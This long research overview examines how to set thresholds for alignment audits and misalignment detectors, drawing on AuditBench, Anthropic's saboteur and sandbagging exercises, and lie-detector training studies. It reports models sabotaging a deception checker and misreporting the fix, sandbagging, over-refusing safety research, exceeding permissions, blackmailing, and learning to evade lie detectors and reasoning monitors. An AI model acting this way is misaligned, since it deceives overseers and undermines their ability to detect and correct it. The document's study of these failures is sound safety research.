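The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat freely with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool set-ups.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
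|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

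The best tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format, where its training not to confess may have less effect. Nearly all of the gain was on models trained from documents. On models trained from demonstrations that also had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the investigator worse.

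Tools that read or alter the model's internals had mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding demonstration-trained models they made almost no difference, and on models with the stronger training they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The tools helped much more in some cases. For example, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On the version where the tools helped most, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model that describes activations in ordinary language.

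Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests in the models that faked test results, and the investigator responded with generic questions about coding. A developer therefore can't infer an audit's miss rate from the accuracy of its tools.

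AuditBench measures whether an investigator can work out which behaviour a model is hiding. It cannot measure how often the investigator would accuse a model that is hiding nothing, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An investigator that knew the 14 possible behaviours could pick ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. The real investigator did not have the list, but it was not penalised for wrong accusations. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reused the investigator and applied a similar standard, counting an audit as successful only if the final report named the specific hidden preference, such as a fondness for owls.

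Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the 58%. If the same investigator reported something alarming about 58% of aligned models, its reports would be no evidence of misalignment.

### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic's April update describes several exercises in which the company tried its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

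| Misaligned models | Found | Benign comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective | 1 of 1 | None described |
| Ten quirks given to Claude Sonnet 3.5 by a prompt | 7 of 10 | None described |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 variants from training that led to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 4 of 4 | Four, all with some concerning behaviour |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants trained to sabotage Anthropic | 3 of 3 | Two, neither flagged |
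| One model that sabotages code only after repeated use with the same memory file | 0 of 1 | None described |

The first row hides some variation, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that only three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

The automated audit ranked all four reward-hacking variants as less aligned than their baselines, and a brief manual review found deception in each that would have prompted a major investigation in a real release. But the review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. The exercise shows that the audit can rank models correctly, but not that a fixed threshold would have cleared the baselines.

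Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise with two benign models in detail in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained the saboteurs on examples of sabotage in Anthropic's internal work but did not train them to hide it. When asked to repair a crashing program that checks other models' outputs for deception, one saboteur made the program return an empty list of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which were saboteurs.

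The researcher classified all five correctly, but the automated auditor's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Although its scores for individual transcripts almost always distinguished the sabotage, the other two saboteurs' averages were no higher than those of the benign models, which also behaved erratically. The researcher caught these two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averaging scores has the same weakness as counting flags. It can hide serious misbehaviour that is rare when minor misbehaviour is common, so someone has to read the worst cases.

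Treutlein and colleagues point out that the benign models were more misaligned than Anthropic's released models, and that the audit would have worked without a human if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released ones. One benign model gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. This misbehavior made the exercise harder than a real audit, but it was also easier because the saboteurs didn't try to hide.

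The researcher was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being one. A developer would have to adjust these figures for its own prior before using them to decide on a release. If the researcher started from even odds and the developer's prior is 5%, the 97% becomes 63%. A benign model rated just below 50% drops to just below 5%, which is still high enough to flag if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

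The audit missed the model in the last row of the table because its trigger never came up. As with the saboteurs, nobody had trained it to hide what it was doing. Anthropic says that its post-deployment monitoring does detect this model's sabotage, and that its own staff do not currently use models in a way that would trigger it. That is reasonable for a model that stays inside the company, but less reassuring for a public release, where the developer has little control over how customers set up the model's memory.

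### Audits that include aligned models

An auditor that expects to find a problem may also report one in an aligned model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They studied the case where a company lets customers fine-tune its models (train them further on the customer's own data). They used eight models that a customer had in effect sabotaged to remove the safeguards, and five with harmless fine-tuning. In each of 20 audits per model, an agent inspected the training data, questioned the model before and after fine-tuning, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

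With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, using a threshold of 9. Allowing 5% false alarms raised this only to 60.1%. The AUROC was 0.811, which implies that the detection rate averages only about 83% across thresholds that allow more than 5% false alarms. A developer that needed a very low miss rate would have to reject most of the harmless models.

Some of the high scores for harmless models reflected real weaknesses. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Giving the agent more tools helped it find such weaknesses, so scores rose for some harmless models as well as for the attacks. Egler and colleagues observe that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave. A developer setting a threshold therefore needs to know how high an ordinary aligned model scores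 after an equally thorough search.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that automated auditors' scores for the same coding agents can also depend on the resources the auditors are given, such as a codebase. A developer that changes its auditor's resources should recalibrate the threshold.

Egler and colleagues also tried combining audits. A second agent read the reports of ten separate audits, could investigate further, and gave a final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the models, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% at a zero false alarm rate. At a 5% false alarm rate the gain was much smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. Repeating an audit seems to reduce the effect of luck, such as one auditor fixating on a misleading example. It probably helps less with attacks that every auditor finds hard to recognise.

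This auditor could compare each model with an earlier version that Egler and colleagues assumed was harmless, an advantage that the developer of a new model lacks. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues gave the second team only a weaker model known to be benign for comparison. Three of the five unknown models were benign, and the other two were sandbaggers, trained to imitate a weaker model unless a hidden password or format appeared in the prompt.

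The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and one sandbagger, and wrote that it was confident the other sandbagger was the only model fit to deploy. A probe had given that sandbagger high deception scores across many tests, but the team did not trust the probe enough to act on those scores.

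In a second phase, the team could also train the models. It trained models on a single correct answer to a test and looked for a large jump in performance, which would suggest hidden ability. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed and led it to clear one benign model, but it didn't get to another benign model. The team also lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, partly because it ran out of time to run the relevant test. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

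The first team had designed two of the benign models to cause false alarms, so ordinary aligned models would look suspicious less often than the benign models in the game did. In an easier practice game without such tricks, the second team raised no false alarms. But the third benign model in the main game had no planted habits. It was a copy of the weak model that the team already knew to be benign, with extra layers that did nothing. Because the team expected a larger model to be more capable, it mistook the copy's ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

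### What a handful of test models can show

None of these exercises included enough models to estimate an error rate precisely. If an audit makes no errors on $n$ independent models, its true error rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the minimum calibration set size for a cap.

| Result | Highest error rate consistent with it |
|---|---|
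| No false alarms on 2 benign models | 78% |
| No misses on 3 misaligned models | 63% |
| No misses on 4 misaligned models | 53% |
| No misses on 14 misaligned models | 19% |

Running more audits on the same models does not improve these limits much. Egler and colleagues' 1% false alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, but those audits covered only five harmless models, and a sixth might trigger false alarms far more often. AuditBench has 56 models, but they cover only 14 behaviours and share one base model. An investigator that caught all 56 would show a miss rate below 19% if we treat only the behaviours as independent, or below about 5% if we treat every model as independent.

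Catching all 14 misaligned models in a test would be weak support for deploying a model that passes the same audit when a miss is catastrophic. If the developer began by considering every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, its average estimate of the miss rate after 14 successes would be one in 16, or about 6%. With a 5% prior probability of misalignment, a model that passed would have a 0.33% chance of being misaligned, even if the audit never raised a false alarm. Deploying it would be right only if a miss were less than about 300 times as bad as a false alarm, and only if real misaligned models were no harder to catch than the 14 in the test.

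## What happens to a flagged model: discarding and retraining

The loss from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. A developer that gives up on the project after flagging an aligned model loses everything that model would have been worth, while one that can quickly train an equally good replacement loses only a little time and money. The earlier calculations took this loss as given, but to work it out the developer has to put a value on trying again.

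### The value of another attempt

Let $B$ be the value of deploying an aligned model, $L$ the expected loss from deploying a misaligned one, and $V$ the value of rejecting the model and trying again. If the model's score implies a probability $p$ that it is misaligned, deploying it is worth $(1-p)B - pL$ on average. Rejecting it is worth $V$, so rejection is better when

$$p > \frac{B-V}{B+L}$$

This is the same rule as the one for weighing costs, with a false alarm costing $B-V$ and a miss costing $L+V$. The cost of a miss includes $V$ because a developer that deploys a misaligned model also gives up the chance to replace it before deployment.

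Suppose $L$ is 100 times $B$. If a rejection ends the project, $V$ is zero and the developer should reject any model with more than about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If another attempt is worth 90% of $B$, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The threshold should therefore be stricter when retraining is cheap, because the developer loses little by rejecting an aligned model.

The value of trying again itself depends on the threshold, since the replacement has to pass the same test. Suppose each new attempt costs $c$, the attempts are independent, and the developer continues until a model passes. If a model that passes has a probability $q$ of being misaligned, then

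$$V = (1-q)B - qL - \frac{c}{P(\text{pass})}$$

The best threshold maximizes $V$. The table gives this threshold for the original detector from the worked example, with a prior of 5% and $L = 100B$.

| Cost of each new attempt | Value of trying again | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Average runs until a model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new attempt possible | 0 | 0.17 | 43% | 3.4% | – |
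| $0.3B$ | $0.13B$ | 0.10 | 46% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| $0.1B$ | $0.58B$ | −0.26 | 60% | 1.2% | 2.7 |
| $0.01B$ | $0.89B$ | −0.93 | 83% | 0.17% | 6.0 |

If a new attempt costs more than about $0.37B$, the developer should give up after a rejection. Below that, the threshold gets stricter as attempts get cheaper. When an attempt costs 1% of what an aligned model is worth, the developer should reject five aligned models out of six.

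### How many runs a strict threshold takes

On average the developer needs $1/P(\text{pass})$ training runs to get one model it can deploy. The next table compares a lenient threshold with two stricter ones, again at a prior of 5%.

| Threshold | Candidates that pass | Runs per accepted model | Aligned models discarded per accepted model | Chance the accepted model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
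| 1 | 81% | 1.2 | 0.19 | 1.0% |
| 0.17 | 54% | 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.31% |
| −0.98 | 16% | 6.4 | 5.1 | 0.05% |

Moving the threshold from 1 to −0.98 adds about five training runs per accepted model and makes that model about 21 times less likely to be misaligned. The stricter threshold is better if $B+L$ is more than about 550 times the cost of a run. Even a moderate harm could therefore justify it for a small model that costs little to train, while the harm would have to be enormous to justify it for a frontier model. Frontier models are also the kind that could cause harm on that scale.

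A better detector reduces the number of runs far more than cheaper training could. The detector whose means are 4 apart, with a threshold of about 1, needs only 1.25 runs per accepted model, which has less than a 0.01% chance of being misaligned.

### Discarding failures instead of training against the detector

Five extra runs may be more than a developer can afford. A tempting shortcut is to penalize the model during training whenever the detector gives it a suspicious score. Nearly every finished model would then pass, so the developer would need about one run.

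Matt MacDermott argues that this loses most of the detector's value. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview of the dispute, summarises his argument. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) MacDermott imagines a developer with a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, of which only 10% work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails the test would let it pass while still misaligned.

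Suppose first that the developer tests only finished models. It picks an idea at random, trains a model, and discards the model and starts again if it fails the test. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would produce aligned models, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would produce misaligned models, and 90 of those would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test. A training run that was heading for a detectably misaligned model can avoid the penalty through a small change that doesn't alter the model's aims. If this usually happens, nearly every model passes and only 10% of them are aligned, the same as if the developer had never used the test.

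Discarding and retraining differ because a discarded model has no influence on the next one. The developer draws again from the same population, so passing the test remains as informative as it was when the test's error rates were measured. Retraining adjusts the weights many times in whatever direction reduces the penalty, so it can produce a misaligned model that passes, even if such models would rarely arise by chance.

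The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a prediction about how training behaves, and it could be wrong. A penalty might push some runs towards real alignment. Even if the prediction is right, a 50% chance of misalignment is far too high for a developer that should reject anything above 1%. MacDermott's argument shows which use of a detector is better, but not whether the resulting model is fit to deploy. Discarding and retraining also takes 5.6 runs per accepted model on average, because only 18% of attempts pass.

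### Attempts that share the same flaws

The 50% also depends on the attempts being independent, but one company's attempts share data, code, staff and assumptions about what makes a model aligned. Alignment might also be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. A failed test is therefore evidence that the next attempt is more likely to be misaligned too.

Suppose the developer thinks it is equally likely to be in an easy world, where 90% of its attempts would produce an aligned model, or a hard world, where only 10% would. The test is still 90% accurate, so 82% of attempts pass in the easy world and only 18% pass in the hard world. Each failure therefore makes the hard world much more likely.

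| Failures before the first pass | Chance of the easy world, given those failures | Chance the model that passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 18% | 74% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 59% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 52% |

All four models passed the same test, but the chance of misalignment is 10% for a model that passes on the first try and 48% for one that passes after three failures. A developer that ignored the failures would estimate 10% for both.

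In the extreme case, either every attempt produces an aligned model or none does. If the chance that every attempt does is 10%, a developer that keeps training new models until one passes the test will always end up with a model, but that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned. Discarding failures is then as useless as training against the test. The test would still help a developer that tried once and stopped after a failure, because a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned.

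A flag should worry the developer more when most flagged models are misaligned. That is the case in MacDermott's example, so a flag there is strong evidence that the ideas are bad. With the original detector and a prior of 5%, most flags are false alarms, so a flag is weaker evidence. If the developer thought it equally likely that 1% or 9% of its attempts were misaligned, one flag at a threshold of 1 would raise its estimate of the chance that the next attempt is misaligned only from 5% to 5.6%.

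Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview contains some evidence that repeated training attempts produce similar models. Anthropic argues that, because earlier Claude models showed no sign of dangerous coherent goals in heavy use, a model from a similar training process probably lacks them too. It also reports that researchers who tried to create coherent or subtle misalignment could not readily do so with small changes to its normal training. Both points suggest a low prior probability of misalignment. But if successive models are so similar, finding one misaligned would be more reason to suspect its replacement. Anthropic gives its argument less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than earlier releases, and the attempts to create misalignment used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

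Repeated attempts also undermine a cap on the miss rate. At a threshold of 0.17, a misaligned model has a 3.4% chance of passing. If a training method always produces misaligned models and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is 16% after five attempts and about 50% after 20. A developer that has promised a 1% cap and might make five attempts should therefore cap the miss rate of each test at 0.2%. With the original detector, this raises the false alarm rate from 63% to 81%.

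After a failure, a developer has good reason to change its training method instead of running it again. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the next attempt's chance of success depends on how far back the developer restarts training and how much it has learned about what went wrong. If the developer finds a specific cause and removes it, the earlier failure is weaker evidence about the new model. If it changes only the random seed, it is mostly testing the same method again.

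### The proxies already in training

A second objection to MacDermott is that the line between training and testing is less clear than the example suggests. Neel Nanda, one of Smith and colleagues' co-authors, argues in an essay quoted in the overview that all alignment training applies pressure to some imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Human raters, for instance, reward answers that look honest to them. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internals. Internals might even help the developer specify things that behaviour cannot, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew somebody was watching.

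A developer can compare discarding flagged models with training against the test, using a penalty for being flagged, by estimating the odds that an attempt is aligned and the likelihood ratio of a pass. In MacDermott's example, the odds are 1 to 9 and a pass is 9 times as likely from an aligned model, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. If the penalty makes the test uninformative, it has to raise the share of aligned attempts from 10% to 50% to do equally well. If a pass remains 3 times as likely from an aligned model, raising the share to 25% is enough. A penalty that raises the share above the required level is worth using, and it also saves several training runs.

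The developer may not be able to tell whether this has happened, because once the detector has shaped the model, a good score could mean either that the model is aligned or that it has learned to evade the detector. Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that what matters is having a detector that has not been used in training. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one that trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. A developer that trains on the internals may have nothing left to check if the warning signs disappear.

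Nanda thinks this treats internals too much like a single thing. If training defeats a linear probe, a more complex probe or an activation oracle might still work. Nanda also distinguishes between training against a frozen probe and retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. With a frozen probe, the developer can probably fit a new one afterwards and use it for the final test. Retraining the probe regularly seems more likely to leave a model that no probe can read, although it would probably also make the model's training more effective.

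*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that developers should use some of their proxies in training and keep others for evaluation. This works only if the two sets fail in different ways, since a second probe built on the same labels may miss the same cases as the first. The overview also supports using proxies to remove sloppiness and reward hacking more strongly than using them to remove scheming. A developer that catches a model scheming should probably just not deploy it.

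### What happened when researchers trained with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a detector influences training. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. In one, an executive asks an app's AI whether anything unusual has happened. The AI admits in the truthful answer that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and denies any problem in the deceptive one.

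Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They then simulated cheap human raters, who prefer a lie unless they notice it, and showed them the detector's warnings. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. They trained models on the resulting preferences.

A lie picked at random would earn more than the truth on average only if the detector caught less than about a third of lies. But when a model could try out its own answers during training, it became overwhelmingly deceptive with detectors that caught less than about 70%, and in some runs more than 85% of its answers were deceptive. The gap between a third and 70% suggests that the models learned which lies would escape the detector, as we would expect from MacDermott's argument.

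Other runs produced honest models. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. A stronger penalty for drifting from an earlier, mostly honest version of the model also increased honesty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

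The training method also made a large difference. In *off-policy* training, a model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of generating its own, so it has less chance to learn what the detector misses. Deception stayed below 25% in off-policy runs at realistic detection rates.

These results affect where to set the threshold during training. The detector caught about 68% of lies when Cundy and Gleave allowed it to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when they allowed 1%. A developer that chose the 0.1% rate to save reviewers' time could end up training deceptive models instead of honest ones. A false alarm at this stage only sends an answer to a more careful reviewer, which is a minor loss compared with rejecting a finished model.

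The evasion was also incomplete. In one run where 93% of answers were lies, almost all the lies scored below the training threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught some of these lies, with more false alarms. A developer that tests a finished model at the threshold used in training is therefore using a threshold that training has taught the model to stay below.

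Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and small models that had already had honesty training, so the 70% figure is unlikely to apply to a frontier model. They expect lies to be easier to detect in larger models, but they also expect those models to learn faster from the few lies the detector misses. They are unsure whether frontier developers could tolerate a strong penalty on drift. They recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies, preferring off-policy methods and strong penalties on drift, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion.

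Other experiments have also had mixed results. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while penalising signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. Josh Levy objected that the monitor saw only the reasoning and not the model's actions, so hiding the intention was the easiest way to avoid the penalty. In an Anthropic experiment that rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for planting flaws in code, the model got past a monitor of its output and a monitor of its reasoning when it faced them separately, but its reasoning did not help it get past both together. Combining different checks may therefore make training against them safer, though a developer would still need another check to know whether it had worked.

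### Anthropic's practice of keeping its outer checks out of training

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set that they use only at the end. Anthropic's policy is to treat what it calls its "outer layer" of oversight as a test set. This layer consists of monitoring during training, the alignment audit, and monitoring after deployment. Anthropic says it does not train against these checks or use them to compare possible fixes.

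When one of the outer checks finds a problem, Anthropic builds a simple, fixed evaluation that reproduces it to use as the validation set. The data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the evaluation nor the original incident. If the model then also behaves better on the outer checks, the improvement has carried over to situations it did not train on.

Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests to help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between two sets of safety training data, which led the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Anthropic corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Anthropic took several months to develop fixes for blackmail by models acting as agents, and it has deliberately left some other issues alone because it does not understand their causes well enough.

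Anthropic's results suggest why the separation matters. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. The monitor still rated all of them as severe issues after one attempt. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the examples dropped below the threshold. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train against this monitor. Training against it would give a model many more than 50 attempts.

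The policy has had exceptions. Some of the training examples taken from earlier models were selected by filters that could read written reasoning. A technical error also gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mostly in computer use and office work. Anthropic does not know how much this affected Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing it down. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

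Indirect influence is harder to avoid. Staff who used an early version of Mythos Preview saw it exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, so Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this. Anthropic designed these tasks without consulting its evaluations, and gave no reward for finishing them, so that the model would gain nothing by misbehaving more discreetly. This is much better than penalising a bad audit score. But the outer checks still influenced what Anthropic trained on, and Anthropic acknowledges that frequent changes in response to an evaluation can have a similar effect to training on it. It would help to record how many rounds of changes each check has prompted, and to lower its estimated detection rate as that number grows.

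### What a false alarm costs in practice

The loss from a false alarm, $B-V$, includes the compute for another run, the value of the work the model would have done during the delay, and the risk that the replacement will be worse or will also fail. As before, it excludes money already spent.

Suppose an aligned model would be useful for 12 months before something better replaces it. If a complete restart takes three months and uses compute worth 10% of $B$, each new attempt costs about $0.35B$. At that cost, retraining is only slightly better than giving up, so the best threshold is about 0.15, barely stricter than without retraining. If the developer can repeat only the last stages of training, taking one month and compute worth 2% of $B$, an attempt costs about $0.1B$ and the best threshold is about −0.26.

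But a partial restart may leave the original problem in place. Anthropic says misalignment can come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, if later training fails to remove behaviour learned there. If a partial restart always preserved the first model's alignment or misalignment, a flag at 0.17 would raise the replacement's prior from 5% to 10.5%. A replacement that then passed would have a 0.7% chance of being misaligned instead of 0.3%, even if its score varied independently of the first one. A partial restart may also preserve harmless quirks that set off the detector. The developer may then pay for several attempts and get a false alarm each time, when fixing the detector would have been cheaper.

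Developers do not publish what it costs them to discard a frontier model, but recent delays give some idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The company has now put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident prompted the delay, so it illustrates what a developer gives up by waiting rather than how it responds to a flagged model. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

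Holding back a finished model is closer to what happens after a flag. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During that time, some customers had access through a limited release and Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, so Anthropic would have lost more under a complete ban.

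The cost to the company can be very different from the effect on AI progress as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

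Restricting the use of a finished model may matter more than starting the next one late. Anthropic is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The comparison is inexact because the waiting period would apply to every new model, while the six-week delay happens once. Still, it suggests that a developer estimating the losses from a false alarm should count lost internal use of the model as well as lost sales.

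Outsiders have trouble checking any of these costs. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can confirm when training starts. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The share price is of little help in judging the costs because, although it rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. A regulator should therefore ask for supporting figures if a developer justifies a lenient threshold by the high cost of retraining.

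At a threshold of 0.17, nine in ten flagged models are aligned, and managers may start to overrule the detector after seeing several expensive rejections turn out to be mistakes. If they overrule more than about 13% of flags without being able to tell which are correct, the developer deploys more misaligned models than it would with a threshold of 1 that everyone obeyed. A developer choosing a strict threshold should therefore decide who can overrule a flag and what evidence they need, and budget for the extra training runs, before any model is flagged.

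## One model type running as many copies

The analysis so far treats a deployed model as a single unit, with one benefit if it is aligned and one expected loss if it is misaligned. In practice, developers run many *copies* of a model, which are instances that share the same weights. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that because software is easy to duplicate, a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company in which AIs do all the work, including management. If those AIs are all copies of one model, a single deployment decision determines whether the entire workforce is aligned.

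Comparing two organisations with 1,000 AI agents each shows what copying changes. In the first, each agent is a separately trained model that has passed its own test. In the second, all 1,000 agents are copies of one model that the developer has trained and tested. No developer would train 1,000 frontier models for this, but the first organisation is a useful benchmark because its misses are independent of one another. Both developers use the original detector from the worked example with a threshold of 0.17. At a prior of 5%, a model that passes has a 0.31% chance of being misaligned.

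### The same average, a different spread

Both organisations have 3.1 misaligned agents on average, because each agent has the same 0.31% chance of being misaligned. With separate agents, the actual number is usually close to that average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. It exceeds nine in only about one in 700 organisations. With copies, the number is 0 in 99.69% of cases and 1,000 in the other 0.31%.

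In the worst 1% of outcomes, an organisation of 1,000 separate agents has 8.7 misaligned agents on average, while an organisation of 1,000 copies has 311. If both grew to a million agents, the misaligned share in those outcomes would fall from 0.87% to about 0.33% for separate agents but stay at 31% for copies.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this. They split each agent's losses into an individual part and a part caused by a shock common to all agents. As the number of agents grows, the individual parts average out, leaving the common part. They also simulated a fleet of customer-service agents and calculated how much money per agent would cover the losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. A single agent needed \$2,245. With 256 agents, the amount fell to \$153 each if the agents were independent, but only to \$782 if they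 shared one base model. The parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold gap is not an estimate for any real fleet.

### How many misaligned agents a catastrophe needs

Whether copies are more dangerous than separate agents depends on how harm grows with the number of misaligned agents. If harm is proportional to that number, the expected harm is the same for both, so a developer that minimises expected harm has no reason to prefer one to the other.

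Many catastrophes would instead require a minimum number of misaligned agents. One with access to a dangerous system might be enough, or a large group might have to act together, for example to disable every safeguard at once. The table gives the chance that each organisation has enough misaligned agents for a catastrophe.

| Misaligned agents needed | 1,000 separate agents | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
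| 1 | 95.5% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.31% |
| 9 | 0.47% | 0.31% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.31% |
| 100 | Less than 1 in $10^{100}$ | 0.31% |

If one misaligned agent is enough to cause a catastrophe, running 1,000 copies of one model is about 300 times safer than running 1,000 separately developed agents. With separate agents, the developer takes the 0.31% risk of misalignment 1,000 times, so the chance that all of them are aligned is $0.9969^{1000}$, or 4.5%. To reduce the overall risk to 0.31%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about −3.7, and fewer than one candidate in 8,000 would pass.

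If a catastrophe requires a tenth of the workforce to act together, separate agents are almost perfectly safe, while copies are no safer than before. Copies become the greater risk once a catastrophe requires ten misaligned agents, which is only 1% of the workforce. Copying is therefore more dangerous for most catastrophes that need a conspiracy, but safer for those a single agent could cause.

The tiny figure in the last row depends on misaligned agents leaving the others unchanged. Nagaraj and Lee model a problem that spreads from agent to agent over a random network. If each affected agent passes it on to fewer than one other on average, outbreaks stay small. Above that level, an outbreak can reach a large share $S$ of the network, where

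$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

and $\beta$ is the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the problem. At $\beta = 1.5$, $S$ is 58%, which is also the chance that an outbreak from a randomly chosen agent becomes a large one. An organisation of separate agents starts with about three misaligned ones, so it would have an 84% chance of a large outbreak. Independence at the time of training is then worth very little.

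It is unclear how close real agents are to that level. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) cites an experiment in which misaligned ideas spread between agents but were easy to contain. Anderson adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

Counting misaligned agents also leaves out harm that no single agent intends. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found that agents with alignment training could still act in misaligned ways as a group. In a hacking campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers had Claude break harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces and gave the pieces to other instances of Claude. A detector that scores one instance at a time could clear every agent in such a group, whether or not they were copies.

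### Partial correlation

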